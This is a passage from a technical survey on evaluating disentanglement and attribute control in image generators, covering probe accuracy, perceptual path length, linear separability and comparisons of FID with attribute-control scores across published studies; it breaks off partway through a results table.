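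A regressor's systematic errors can hide a generator's mistakes or make a correct generator look wrong. Regressors often pull uncertain readings towards the average of their training data. Suppose a regressor outputs only 80% of a head's true tilt. When asked for a 20-degree tilt, a generator that produces 25 degrees gets a reading of 20 and looks correct, while one that produces 20 degrees gets a reading of 16 and looks wrong.

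Angles that cover a full circle cause problems for probes, as they do for codes. If a regressor reads 359 degrees for an object at 1 degree, ordinary subtraction gives an error of 358 degrees instead of 2. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) found that training can go wrong for the same reason. Examples on either side of the boundary between 359 and 0 degrees pull the network in opposite directions, and it can settle into a state with large errors. One remedy is to divide the angle into categories and give partial credit for neighbouring ones, including across the boundary. Compared with the same categories without partial credit, this removed every observed training failure and lowered the average error on 14 of 16 network designs. RC-49 covers only a quarter turn, so the boundary does not affect it.

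For a classifier, the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose a generator produces the requested attribute in 80% of its images, and the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the attribute is present. The probe then reports success in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the images. A researcher who knows the probe's accuracy can reverse the calculation:

true success rate = (reported rate − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

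This recovers the true success rate of 80%. If the probe were right on only 80% of generated images, the same 74% would mean a true success rate of 90%. The correction is useful only when the probe's accuracy is measured on images like those it judges.

A generator can also learn to score well by exploiting the probe's weaknesses. Deng and colleagues used the same face recognition and reconstruction networks to train DiscoFaceGAN and to score it, so any weakness the generator exploited in training would also raise its score. Ding and colleagues also used a regressor in training, to penalise compressed images whose predicted label was off by more than 5% of the label range. This would make their Label Scores misleadingly good only if the regressor used for testing has the same weaknesses. A safer test uses a probe whose design and training images differ from those of any network used to train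 the generator.

### Testing the probe

The first test of a probe is its accuracy on real, labeled images that it was not trained on. *RA-ClipScore* reports such a test for 28 facial attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled by attribute. To make the test harder, the researchers added 12 irrelevant attributes, such as "giraffe". For each attribute, they marked the highest-scoring images as positive, marking as many images as really had the attribute.

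| Probe | Accuracy | Correct among images marked positive |
|---|---|---|
| HCS | 79.3% | 54.2% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 79.4% | 54.5% |
| RA-ClipScore | 79.8% | 55.2% |

(The last column is the micro-averaged F1 score, which equals this share when the number marked matches the number of true positives.)

These figures imply that only about 23% of the labels are positive, so a probe that always answered "absent" would be right about 77% of the time. An accuracy of almost 80% is only slightly better. All three probes are therefore unreliable on individual images, and the improvement over the older ones is small. Tuning the wording of the RA-ClipScore prompts on 1,000 labelled photographs raised the share of correct positives to 73.7%, but this requires labels for every attribute.

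The probes detect some attributes better than others. *RA-ClipScore* measures how far apart the scores of images with and without an attribute lie, in standard deviations, on a mixture of faces and furniture. The average gap was 2.03 for small details such as glasses, and 1.13 for attributes of the whole face such as sex. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a probe can be right about 84% of the time with a gap of 2.03 and about 71% with a gap of 1.13. An average over all attributes can therefore combine reliable measurements with unreliable ones.

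A probe's score for one attribute may also depend partly on another attribute. *RA-ClipScore* repeated the test in which only men wear glasses in sets A and B and only women do in set C. The SaD for glasses alone was 4.52 for A against B and 693.97 for A against C. If the sets had the same number of people with glasses, as in the original test, a perfect probe would give no increase, so the increase would mean that the probe scores glasses differently on men and women. If the numbers differed, the increase would be justified, but the test would no longer isolate the combination of sex and glasses.

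Prompt wording also affects the SaD rankings. Across four versions of the two texts, the same attribute always had the highest SaD, but agreement between the full rankings was only moderate, at 0.454 on a scale from 0 to 1. The top-ranked attribute is therefore more reliable than the order of the rest.

Comparisons with people test whether a score tracks what viewers notice. Kim and colleagues gave 40 people a reference set of faces, half of them smiling, and asked whether a second set differed in how many were smiling. Both SaD and the share of people who noticed a difference rose steeply once fewer than 30% or more than 80% of the second set smiled. When people ranked three sets by how closely the link between being a man and smiling matched that in a reference set, about 94% of their placements agreed with PaD. These surveys used real photographs, so they do not show how well the probe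 works on generated images.

Generated images can have blurred details, odd textures or combinations of attributes that are rare in the probe's training data. To test the probe on them, someone has to label a random sample by hand, because an image may not have the attribute value that was requested. If the probe matches the human labels on about 80% of 400 images, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The sample should include images the probe classifies as failures as well as successes, because mistakes in the two groups distort the measured success rate in opposite directions.

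## Path length, separability and other scores of the latent space

A probe can check photographs for an attribute only if someone has named the attribute and trained the probe to recognise it. Scores such as MIG need recorded factors, which photographs lack, and an encoder, which many generators don't have. Some researchers therefore judge a generator by how its images change as its latent codes vary.

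Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) faced this problem when they introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. They wanted to compare it with an ordinary GAN that had no encoder, and they did not want to spend effort on an extra network outside the generator, so they proposed two scores, perceptual path length (PPL) and linear separability.

### Missing combinations and curved latent spaces

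In StyleGAN, an eight-layer mapping network turns 512 random numbers, z, into 512 other numbers, w. A synthesis network then generates the image, and w adjusts its features at every layer. The latent spaces of z and w are called Z and W. A traditional generator feeds z directly into its first layer and has no W.

Karras and colleagues argue that Z cannot be fully disentangled if some combinations of attributes are missing from the training data. Their example is a set of faces with no long-haired men. Suppose masculinity and hair length both run from 0 to 1, and the training faces cover all combinations evenly except those where both exceed 0.5. If independent codes controlled masculinity and hair length, some generated faces would have the missing combination, and the discriminator would learn to reject them.

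To match the data, the generator has to make the effect of one code depend on the other. For example, the second code could set hair length at full strength for faces with masculinity below 0.5 and at half strength for the rest. If that code is 0.8, raising the first code until masculinity passes 0.5 also cuts hair length from 0.8 to 0.4. A real generator would spread this change over a range of code values, which bends the mapping from codes to attributes.

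If independent codes each control one attribute, the attributes they produce are also independent, so the generator can't match data in which attributes are related. This conflict doesn't appear in datasets such as dSprites, which contain every combination of attribute values equally often.

W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap where the missing combination would be. Karras and colleagues expected training to straighten W in this way, because realistic images should be easier to generate from well-separated factors.

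### Perceptual path length

PPL measures how fast the image changes along a path between two random points in the latent space.

1. Draw two random sets of codes and connect them with a path.
2. Pick a random position t on the path, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end.
3. Generate the image at t and the image at t + ε, where ε is 0.0001.
4. Measure the perceptual distance d between the two images.
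5. Divide d by ε², and average the result over 100,000 samples.

PPL = average of d( image at t, image at t + ε ) / ε²

The distance d compares the two images' features in VGG16, an image classifier, with weights fitted to match people's judgments of similarity. It grows with the square of the change, so the formula divides it by ε². A PPL of 400 means an average distance of 0.000004 per step. Paths are straight lines in W but arcs in Z, because the codes in Z are normalised to a fixed length. For faces, Karras and colleagues cropped the images so that the background would not dominate the result.

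If the latent space is curved, a path between two faces without glasses, for example, might take a detour through faces with glasses. Suppose the direct change from one image to the other amounts to 10 units. If the image changes directly and at a constant speed, the PPL for this path is 10² = 100. If all of the change happens in half of the path, the speed there is 20, and the average squared speed over the whole path is 200. A detour that doubles the total change gives 400 even at a constant speed. PPL therefore penalises both detours and sudden jumps.

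### Linear separability

In a well-organised latent space, a flat boundary should separate, for example, the codes for faces with glasses from the codes for faces without them. Linear separability tests this for 40 facial attributes.

1. Train a classifier for each attribute on labelled photographs of celebrities.
2. Generate 200,000 images and classify them.
3. Discard the half about which the classifier is least confident.
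4. Fit a linear boundary in the latent space that predicts the classifier's label from the codes.
5. Calculate the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once the side of the boundary X is known.

Separability = exp( sum over the 40 attributes of H(Y|X) )

The best possible score is 1. The exponential magnifies small differences. If all 40 attributes were equally hard and the boundaries were wrong equally often on both sides, a score of 3.79 would mean errors on about 0.5% of images, 10.78 would mean 1.1%, and 170.29 would mean 2.8%. The classifiers' mistakes also affect the score, although discarding the uncertain images should remove many of them.

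### The StyleGAN results

Karras and colleagues compared traditional and style-based generators with mapping networks of different depths, trained on FFHQ faces. Lower is better in every column.

| Generator | Codes measured | Mapping layers | Separability | PPL, ends of path | PPL, whole path | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 0 | 10.78 | 415.3 | 412.0 | 5.25 |
| Traditional | Z | 8 | 170.29 | 902.0 | 896.2 | 4.87 |
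| Traditional | W | 8 | 6.52 | 212.2 | 324.5 | 4.87 |
| Style-based | Z | 0 | 9.88 | 285.5 | 283.5 | 5.06 |
| Style-based | W | 1 | 6.81 | 209.4 | 219.9 | 4.60 |
| Style-based | W | 2 | 6.25 | 199.9 | 217.8 | 4.43 |
| Style-based | W | 8 | 3.79 | 195.9 | 234.0 | 4.40 |

The second and third rows describe one network, so the images and FID are the same, but the codes are arranged very differently in Z and W. PPL is 896.2 in Z and 324.5 in W, and separability is 170.29 in Z and 6.52 in W.

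The column for the ends of the path uses only positions 0 and 1. A straight line between two points in W can cross regions that the mapping network never reaches, where the synthesis network produces poor images. Measuring at the ends avoids these regions, so the values for W are lower in this column, while those for Z hardly change.

The two scores can rank generators differently. Before Karras and colleagues added random noise to each layer of the style-based generator, its PPL was 446.2, worse than the traditional generator's 412.0, but its separability was far better, at 3.61 against 10.78. Adding the noise cut PPL to 200.5 and left separability almost unchanged, at 3.54. One possible reason is that the noise can determine details such as the placement of single hairs, so w no longer has to control them. Such details would affect PPL much more than they would affect a boundary between,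 for example, male and female faces.

Once the networks had reached full resolution during training, FID and PPL also moved in opposite directions, with FID falling slowly and PPL rising. Karras and colleagues concluded that FID had improved in exchange for more entanglement.

### Two cat generators with the same FID

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* and used PPL for a different purpose, to measure image quality. They compared two generators of cat pictures that had similar FID scores.

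| | Original StyleGAN | Early version of StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 8.53 | 8.53 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| PPL | 924 | 387 |

The second generator produced cat-shaped objects more often. The result was similar for two car generators, which both had an FID of 3.27 but had PPLs of 1,485 and 437. The proposed explanation for the equal FIDs is that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than shape, so an image with convincing fur in the wrong shape can still have realistic features.

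These pairs show a difference in image quality. The comparison did not include any named attribute, so it isn't evidence that the second cat generator has a better code for pose or fur colour.

The link between PPL and quality also held for single images. The researchers measured how fast each image changed when its codes moved slightly. Cat images with scores in the lowest tenth looked good, while those in the highest tenth were often malformed. They suggested that the discriminator penalises broken images, so the generator stretches the regions of latent space that give good images and squeezes bad ones into small regions where the image changes rapidly.

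The PPLs in the two papers are not directly comparable, because the StyleGAN2 paper measured whole images instead of cropped faces. Measured at the ends of the path, the original face model scored 195.9 with the crop and 212.1 without it. Values also differ greatly between image subjects, and the same StyleGAN design scored 1,484.5 on cars.

### When a short path is misleading

In *Dual Contrastive Loss and Attention for GANs*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared StyleGAN2, their improved version of it, and U-Net GAN, a rival design they rebuilt on StyleGAN2's architecture. They found that PPL ranked the models almost in reverse. The fifth dataset, CLEVR, consists of rendered scenes of simple objects.

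| Dataset | U-Net GAN: FID | U-Net GAN: PPL | StyleGAN2: FID | StyleGAN2: PPL | Improved version: FID | Improved version: PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 7.48 | 32 | 4.86 | 47 | 4.63 | 65 |
| Bedrooms | 17.6 | 504 | 4.01 | 976 | 3.31 | 1,830 |
| Churches | 11.7 | 318 | 4.54 | 511 | 3.39 | 1,239 |
| Horses | 20.2 | 296 | 3.91 | 637 | 2.97 | 1,367 |
| CLEVR | 33.3 | 202 | 9.62 | 582 | 5.05 | 106 |

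U-Net GAN had the best PPL on the first four datasets, although it had the worst FID and its images looked worst. Yu and colleagues concluded that PPL was not an effective measure in their experiments. This is strong evidence against using PPL on its own to measure image quality. The comparison did not test attribute control, so it does not show whether PPL measures entanglement. PPL and FID did not always disagree, since the improved version scored better than StyleGAN2 on both measures on CLEVR.

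Lack of variety probably explains part of U-Net GAN's short paths. Its recall was 0.03 on bedrooms and 0.07 on churches, against 0.32 and 0.42 for StyleGAN2. If a generator's images are all alike, they change little from one latent code to the next. A generator that drew the same face for every code would have a PPL of 0. Its separability would also be perfect, because every image would get the same label. U-Net GAN had the best separability on faces of the models tested, at 2.00 against 5.08 for StyleGAN2.

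One reply is to compare PPL only between models with similar FID and recall, as in the cat example. The StyleGAN2 paper also trained its generator towards a constant rate of change instead of the lowest possible one. Its training penalty is

average of ( ‖Jᵀy‖ − a )²

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to w, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. The penalty is smallest when a step of a given size in W changes the image by the same amount, whatever the starting point or direction. On faces, the penalty lowered PPL from 158.0 to 122.5 and barely changed FID (4.38 to 4.34). On cars, PPL fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but FID rose from 2.83 to 3.43.

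A more basic limitation is that a smooth latent space need not have one code per attribute, as generators 1 and 2 show. If d is the squared change in thickness plus the squared change in slant, and paths are straight lines, the PPL is 4 for both generators and for every mixing angle in between. Rotating the codes turns each path into another equally likely path, so the average stays the same. Separability doesn't change either, because the boundary between thick and thin digits is a straight line in both latent spaces, although it runs diagonally in generator 2.

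Both scores are therefore more useful to someone who can move along any direction in the latent space than to someone with one slider per code. Voynov and Babenko describe earlier methods that fit a boundary for an attribute, much as the separability score does, and then edit images by moving perpendicular to it. A good separability score suggests such a direction exists for each of the 40 attributes. The score does not measure how much the attribute changes along that direction or whether other attributes change too.

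### The Hessian Penalty

A generator can also have well-separated codes and a long path. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) defines codes as disentangled when the effect of each one doesn't depend on the values of the others. The second derivative of the image with respect to any two different codes should then be 0. The paper's training penalty adds up the squares of these derivatives.

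They reported PPL because their GANs had no encoder, but argued that their penalty does not simply shorten paths. Their counterexample was G(z) = βz³. Its penalty is 0 because no code interferes with another, but its path can be arbitrarily long. Multiplying β by 10 multiplies the PPL by 100 because the distance is quadratic.

The table shows some of their results for ProGAN, an earlier GAN design, before and after further training with the penalty.

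| Dataset | PPL before | PPL after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings and photographs of shoes | 1,809.7 | 554.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Scenes with one varying factor | 35.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Scenes with four factors, generator with three codes | 720.2 | 61.6 | 3.2 | 26.8 |

In the last row, PPL fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value, but the images became much worse. The factors were also not fully disentangled, because three codes cannot give each of four factors its own code.

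### Traversal perceptual length

Zhu and colleagues designed traversal perceptual length (TPL), a score that does respond to rotated codes. It varies one code at a time from −4 to 4 in 50 steps, instead of following paths between random points. It adds up the perceptual distances between neighbouring images and averages the total over random settings of the other codes. The final score is the sum of these averages over all codes whose average reaches a small threshold, and lower is better.

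They based it on an experiment with the rendered rooms that have separate codes for wall and floor colour. They rotated the two codes by different angles and measured the accumulated distance along one of the rotated axes. The distance was lowest when the axis changed only one colour.

This depends on how the perceptual distance treats combined changes. If d were the squared change in thickness plus the squared change in slant, generators 1 and 2 would get the same TPL. The rooms show that VGG16 features can behave differently, but they do not always do so, and the result was unclear for shape combined with size.

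To test TPL, Zhu and colleagues scored 1,800 of the dSprites models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. They then calculated the rank correlation between TPL and four scores that use the recorded factors.

| Score | All models | Models with more than four active codes |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues' score | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Disentanglement | 0.44 | 0.72 |
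| MIG | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The correlations in the first column are low because some models captured only three of the five factors but still got excellent TPLs, since they had few active codes. Excluding these models requires no labels, because computing TPL already involves counting active codes, but the minimum number of active codes is hard to choose if the number of factors is unknown.

Blur also improves TPL, because it makes neighbouring images more alike. A generator with blurry output can rank above one with more detail even if their codes are about equally disentangled, so TPL needs to be reported with a quality score such as FID.

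### ModelCentrality

Lin and colleagues introduced ModelCentrality with InfoGAN-CR. It uses agreement between models instead of perceptual distance, based on their assumption that well-disentangled models resemble one another, while poorly disentangled ones differ in their own ways.

1. Train many models, each with an encoder.
2. For each pair of models, generate images with one and infer their codes with the other's encoder.
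3. Calculate the FactorVAE score, treating the codes that produced the images as the true factors.
4. Swap the two models, repeat, and average the two scores.
5. Choose the model with the highest average similarity to all the others.

Lin and colleagues applied ModelCentrality to 76 InfoGAN-CR models trained on dSprites and compared it with unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), an earlier method that measures how simply the codes of one model predict those of another. The models that ModelCentrality chose had an average MIG of 0.45, against 0.30 and 0.31 for the models chosen by two versions of UDR.

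The method requires dozens of training runs and an encoder for every model, and it fails if most of the models share the same fault. It is also as tolerant of rotation as the FactorVAE score. It would treat two generators of digits as identical if their codes differed by a 30-degree rotation, because the FactorVAE score is 100% at that angle.

### Guessing which direction moved

Voynov and Babenko search for directions using a network that predicts which direction was used. They also use the network's accuracy as a score, called reconstructor classification accuracy. With their 64 directions on MNIST, random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. To score other sets of directions, such as single codes, they keep the directions fixed and train only the network.

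High accuracy means that the directions have distinct effects. Voynov and Babenko point out that it does not directly measure whether people can interpret them, so they also used human raters. Accuracy also cannot distinguish generators 1 and 2, because a network can identify the code just as easily when thickness and slant increase together as when only thickness increases.

They also had to limit the length of the directions, because otherwise the search often found very long moves that turned nearly every starting image into the same picture. These moves were easy to recognise but useless for editing.

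Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Disentangled Manifolds in GANs*, state that this accuracy cannot evaluate disentanglement, and also report a version of PPL that measures how much an image changes along a discovered direction. On anime faces, their method left accuracy almost unchanged (0.78 against 0.77) but lowered PPL from 179.23 to 99.78. Each score covers a weakness of the other, since a direction that hardly changes the image has a short path but is hard to recognise. Neither score identifies which attribute changed.

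### Later use

Researchers soon used these scores beyond the GANs they were designed for. *Encouraging Disentangled and Convex Representation with Controllable Interpolation Regularization* (2021) applied PPL to both autoencoders and GANs and treated a shorter path as evidence of better disentanglement. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applied Voynov and Babenko's search and its accuracy score to generators of medical images.

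PPL takes more computation for diffusion models than for GANs. With 100,000 samples, it requires 200,000 images, which take 200,000 network runs with a GAN but ten million with a diffusion model that uses 50 denoising steps. The sampler must also add no fresh noise during denoising, because that noise could make two images differ for reasons unrelated to their codes.

Among 2026 work, the traversal-based method by Lang, Rahman and Liu is most similar to TPL and ModelCentrality, because it needs no known factors and combines several training runs.

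## Models scored for both image quality and attribute control

Some studies report both FID and a score of the codes for the same models. The two scores usually agree when some of the models make far better images than others, but they often disagree when image quality is similar. In several comparisons from 2026, the generator with the lowest FID gets the requested attributes wrong in more than half of its images.

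### Six generators of kitchen scenes

Nie and colleagues trained six kinds of model on Isaac3D, their dataset of rendered kitchen scenes, after shrinking the images to 128 by 128 pixels. They tested Info-StyleGAN with 49 million parameters and, because the other models were small, also with 3.4 million. Each figure is the mean of four training runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Model | FID | MIG |
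|---|---|---|
| Info-StyleGAN, larger | 2.19 ± 0.48 | 0.328 ± 0.057 |
| Info-StyleGAN, smaller | 8.10 ± 2.25 | 0.404 ± 0.085 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 80.72 ± 30.79 | 0.342 ± 0.139 |
| β-VAE | 122.6 ± 2.0 | 0.231 ± 0.068 |
| β-TCVAE | 155.4 ± 13.6 | 0.216 ± 0.074 |
| FactorVAE | 305.8 ± 142.1 | 0.245 ± 0.034 |

The larger Info-StyleGAN has the better FID, by 5.91, which is about five times the standard error of the gap. The smaller one has the better MIG, by 0.076, but that gap is only 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The results therefore don't clearly show that the two metrics rank the models in opposite orders.

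FactorVAE and β-VAE also rank in opposite order on MIG and FID. FactorVAE has a slightly higher MIG (0.245 against 0.231) but an FID that is worse by 183. The MIG gap is less than half its standard error, and the FID gap is not significant with four runs because FactorVAE's results varied so much between runs.

The agreement between the scores is better supported. The smaller Info-StyleGAN beats each of the three VAEs on both FID and MIG, and its lead in MIG is more than three standard errors each time. The same model wins on FID and MIG in all nine pairs of one GAN and one VAE, but in only two of the six pairs within a family.

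The MIG column tests encoders, so the table does not show how well each generator follows its codes. Nie and colleagues later removed a term from the training, and MIG-gen collapsed. FID was not among the four scores they used to compare the models in that experiment, so their work does not show whether FID would have changed when control disappeared.

### A trade-off and a two-stage design

*High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between realistic images and disentangled codes. In a β-VAE, pushing the codes harder towards independence also reduces the information they hold about the image, which the decoder needs to reconstruct it. GANs make sharper images, but their codes tend to be more entangled. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor images of VAEs to the assumption of independent factors, which discards related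 factors, and to the simple decoder, which cannot render complex textures.

Their model, ID-GAN, learns the codes and the images one after the other.

1. Train a VAE, such as a β-VAE, and freeze its encoder.
2. Encode real images with it to obtain codes c.
3. Train a GAN whose generator receives c together with random noise s, and reward it when the frozen encoder can recover c from the generated image.

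ID-GAN's objective has the same form as InfoGAN's, with the VAE's frozen encoder in place of Q. InfoGAN trains Q on generated images along with the generator, whereas ID-GAN's encoder is trained beforehand on real images. The noise s can supply details that the VAE missed, such as skin texture.

Lee and colleagues compared four models on dSprites, with five random seeds each, to test whether the two stages matter. They computed FID with a network trained to recognise the dSprites factors instead of Inception, so these values are not comparable with FID values for photographs.

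| Model | FactorVAE score | MIG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.65 ± 0.08 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 37.75 ± 24.58 |
| β-VAE with an added GAN objective | 0.46 ± 0.18 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | 33.54 ± 24.93 |
| ID-GAN, both parts trained together | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 3.18 ± 2.38 |
| ID-GAN, two stages | 0.65 ± 0.08 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 2.00 ± 1.74 |

The FIDs in the last two rows differ by less than their spread, but MIG is 0.13 in one and 0.28 in the other. FID alone would not reveal the damage that joint training did to the codes. Lee and colleagues attribute this damage to the discriminator, which detects fake images by their fine details and so pushes the encoder to use its codes for those details.

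The good disentanglement scores in the last row match the β-VAE's because both come from the same frozen encoder. A second-stage generator that ignored c completely would get the same 0.65 and 0.28, so these scores don't measure whether the generator uses c.

Lee and colleagues tested the generator in a separate experiment on celebrity faces. They gave three GANs the codes of one β-VAE and measured how well an encoder could recover the codes from the generated images. The three included ID-GAN without the reward and a conditional GAN, whose discriminator judges each image together with its code.

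| Generator | FID | Recovery by the frozen encoder | Recovery by a separately trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-GAN without the reward | 5.75 | −65.84 | −20.40 |
| Conditional GAN | 7.07 | −17.39 | −7.57 |
| ID-GAN | 6.61 | −10.25 | −0.19 |

(Recovery is the average log probability of the true code, so higher is better.)

The generator with the best FID produces images that match their codes least well. Lee and colleagues reported no spread for these numbers and considered the three FIDs comparable, so the order of the FIDs may be chance. The difference in code recovery is much harder to dismiss, because the separately trained encoder gave the same order. The paper's pictures also show faces from the first model that clearly do not match the code. The codes come from the β-VAE and have no attribute names, so the experiment measures how well images match their codes, not control of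 a named attribute such as hair colour.

The trade-off does not appear on every dataset. On a version of dSprites with coloured shapes, the β-VAE scored better than the plain VAE on both MIG (0.32 against 0.16) and FID (15.13 against 21.63). FactorVAE was better than both models on each metric, and InfoGAN was the worst, with a MIG of 0.01 and an FID of 30.55. When the shapes lay on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*, InfoGAN had a lower FID than any of the three VAEs (5.77 against 6.35 to 7.79), but its MIG was 0.00. These FIDs are within each other's spread, so FID did not distinguish a model with useless codes from a β-VAE with a MIG of 0.29.

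### Almost equal FIDs on celebrity faces

*Unsupervised Discovery, Control, and Disentanglement of Semantic Attributes* compares two models with nearly equal FIDs on CelebA, 9.90 and 9.91. InfoStyleGAN adds InfoGAN's reward to StyleGAN, much as Nie and colleagues did independently. The other model, which the paper calls InfoGAN, has the same reward but lacks StyleGAN's layer-by-layer control. InfoStyleGAN had the higher MIG for CelebA's 40 labelled attributes, at 0.034 against 0.024.

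The two models show no difference in FID, and the difference in their MIGs may not be real. The paper gives no spread for MIG, and its spreads for FID (0.06 and 0.07) come from five repeated measurements, not from repeated training. Both MIGs are also very small. In InfoStyleGAN, the best match between any code and any attribute had a mutual information of 0.059, less than a tenth of the entropy of an evenly split yes-or-no attribute. Its rows of images showed smoother control than InfoGAN's, but one code tilted the head and also made some faces more masculine, and another sometimes added glasses along with a smile.

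A third version with only categorical codes had the worst FID (14.3) and a MIG of 0.00012. The paper calls this MIG inconclusive because the codes may have followed unlabelled attributes, so the two scores don't necessarily agree. Any low MIG on photographs could have the same explanation.

Plain StyleGAN's FID of 9.08 was better than InfoStyleGAN's by much more than the measurement spread, so adding disentanglement may have slightly reduced image quality, although the paper concludes that it does not hurt it.

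### Scores from different datasets

*IB-GAN* reports both kinds of score for the same seven methods, but never for the same trained model, because it measures disentanglement on drawn shapes and image quality on face photographs and rendered chairs. IB-GAN's own method adds to InfoGAN an upper limit on how much information the codes may pass to the image, with a weight β that sets how strict the limit is.

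| Method | FactorVAE score, dSprites | FID, celebrity faces | FID, chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.40 | 8.4 | 27.9 |
| InfoGAN | 0.61 | 9.3 | 25.6 |
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 7.4 | 25.5 |
| VAE | 0.61 | 129.7 | 56.2 |
| β-VAE | 0.69 | 131.0 | 91.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.79 | 125.0 | 57.3 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 | 109.7 | 44.7 |

IB-GAN is the best GAN and FactorVAE the best VAE in every column of the table, which suggests that image quality and attribute control agree within each family. Across all seven methods, however, the rank correlation between the FactorVAE score and the FID on faces is close to 0, because the GANs have much lower FIDs regardless of how disentangled their codes are.

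An attribute-control score measured on shapes does not apply to a network trained on faces, which has its own arrangement of codes. Even between dSprites and a coloured version of the same shapes, the best weight for the limit changed from 0.141 to 0.071. Properly comparing scores for image quality and attribute control takes a dataset like Isaac3D or a probe for named attributes.

### Composed conditions in 2026

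Recent conditional generators are easier to score for both image quality and attribute control, because the user requests named attributes that a classifier can check. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate alongside FID in nine experiments, requesting one, two or three attributes at once on each of three datasets. The error rate is the share of images in which a pretrained classifier did not find everything requested. The datasets are Positional CLEVR (simple rendered scenes with requested object positions), Relational CLEVR (similar scenes with requested relations between objects) and FFHQ (faces with requested facial attributes).

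Their generator builds an image out of tokens, which are entries in a learned vocabulary of image parts. It combines several conditions by adding up how much each one changes the probability of the next tokens:

ln P(next | all conditions) = ln P(next) + sum over conditions of w × ( ln P(next | condition) − ln P(next) ) + constant

The weight w sets how strongly a condition affects the generator's choice of tokens. For example, if one of two possible tokens has a probability of 50% without any condition and 80% when the request is "smiling", the generator picks that token 80% of the time with a weight of 1 and 98% of the time with a weight of 3. A large weight makes the attribute more reliable, but it also pushes the images towards the most typical smiles, so they vary less than real photographs.

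The next table compares this generator with whichever of the seven models (six when the request had more than one attribute) had the lowest FID in each experiment. This generator had the lowest error rate in all nine experiments.

| Dataset and number of attributes | Model with the lowest FID | Its FID | Its error rate | FID of Stirling and colleagues' model | Error rate of their model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
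| Positional CLEVR, 1 | Theirs | 13.76 | 0.70% | 13.76 | 0.70% |
| Positional CLEVR, 2 | Theirs | 15.30 | 1.82% | 15.30 | 1.82% |
| Positional CLEVR, 3 | Composed GLIDE | 10.51 | 68.64% | 16.23 | 4.96% |
| Relational CLEVR, 1 | GLIDE | 17.61 | 53.80% | 30.00 | 21.84% |
| Relational CLEVR, 2 | GLIDE | 28.56 | 91.14% | 28.87 | 56.94% |
| Relational CLEVR, 3 | Composed GLIDE | 26.11 | 97.20% | 30.34 | 85.70% |
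| FFHQ, 1 | StyleGAN2-ADA | 10.75 | 8.94% | 21.52 | 0.22% |
| FFHQ, 2 | Composed GLIDE | 17.22 | 7.32% | 28.25 | 0.62% |
| FFHQ, 3 | Composed GLIDE | 16.95 | 31.14% | 33.80 | 0.82% |

(GLIDE is a text-to-image diffusion model, and Composed GLIDE combines several requests in a similar way.)

The model with the lowest FID also had the lowest error rate in only two of the nine experiments. With three facial attributes, the generator with the lowest FID failed on almost a third of requests, while another failed on fewer than one in a hundred.

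The rank correlation between FID and errors across all the models depends on the dataset. A positive value means that models with a lower FID tend to make fewer errors. The correlation ranges from 0.39 to 0.52 on Positional CLEVR, from −0.21 to 0.26 on Relational CLEVR, and from −0.60 to −0.31 on FFHQ, a dataset of faces, where models with a better FID tended to have worse control. Each correlation is based on only six or seven models.

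On Positional CLEVR, StyleGAN2's FID improved from 51.37 to 19.01 as the number of requested positions rose from one to three, but its error rate went from 98.96% to 100%, so the better FID did not reflect better control. Models with similar control can also have different FIDs. With one requested relation, an older energy-based model had nearly the same error rate as Stirling and colleagues' model (21.86% against 21.84%) but a much worse FID (44.41 against 30.00).

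Two things limit this evidence. The figures for the other models come from an earlier paper, so part of the difference in FID could be due to how each group calculated it. The classifier also checks only whether the requested attributes are present, not how strong they are. If a generator were asked to add a smile and also changed the hairstyle, the result would still count as correct.

### Removing attribute guidance

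Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDiffusion*, took one part out of a system and reported both kinds of score. Their aim is to make shareable substitutes for private pictures. Each new image should keep the attributes of a source picture, such as hair colour or a medical finding, but show a different person. One diffusion model receives an encoding of the source's attributes and a second receives an encoding of the source's identity. At each denoising step, the system combines their predictions, A and I:

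prediction = A + w × (A − I)

With w = 1, the system steers the image towards the attributes and away from the person's identity. With w = 0, it uses only the attribute model. With w = −1, it uses only the identity model, so the attributes don't steer the image. Dombrowski and colleagues compared these settings on CelebA faces and chest X-rays, starting from random noise.

The attribute match was measured with an encoder, as the similarity between the attributes of the generated image and those of its source, where 1 is a perfect match. A classifier was also trained on the generated images and tested on real ones. Its score, the AUC, is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

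| Setting | Faces: FID | Faces: attribute match | Faces: AUC | X-rays: FID | X-rays: attribute match | X-rays: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity model only (w = −1) | 7.9 | 0.779 | 86.69% | 9.4 | 0.851 | 68.03% |
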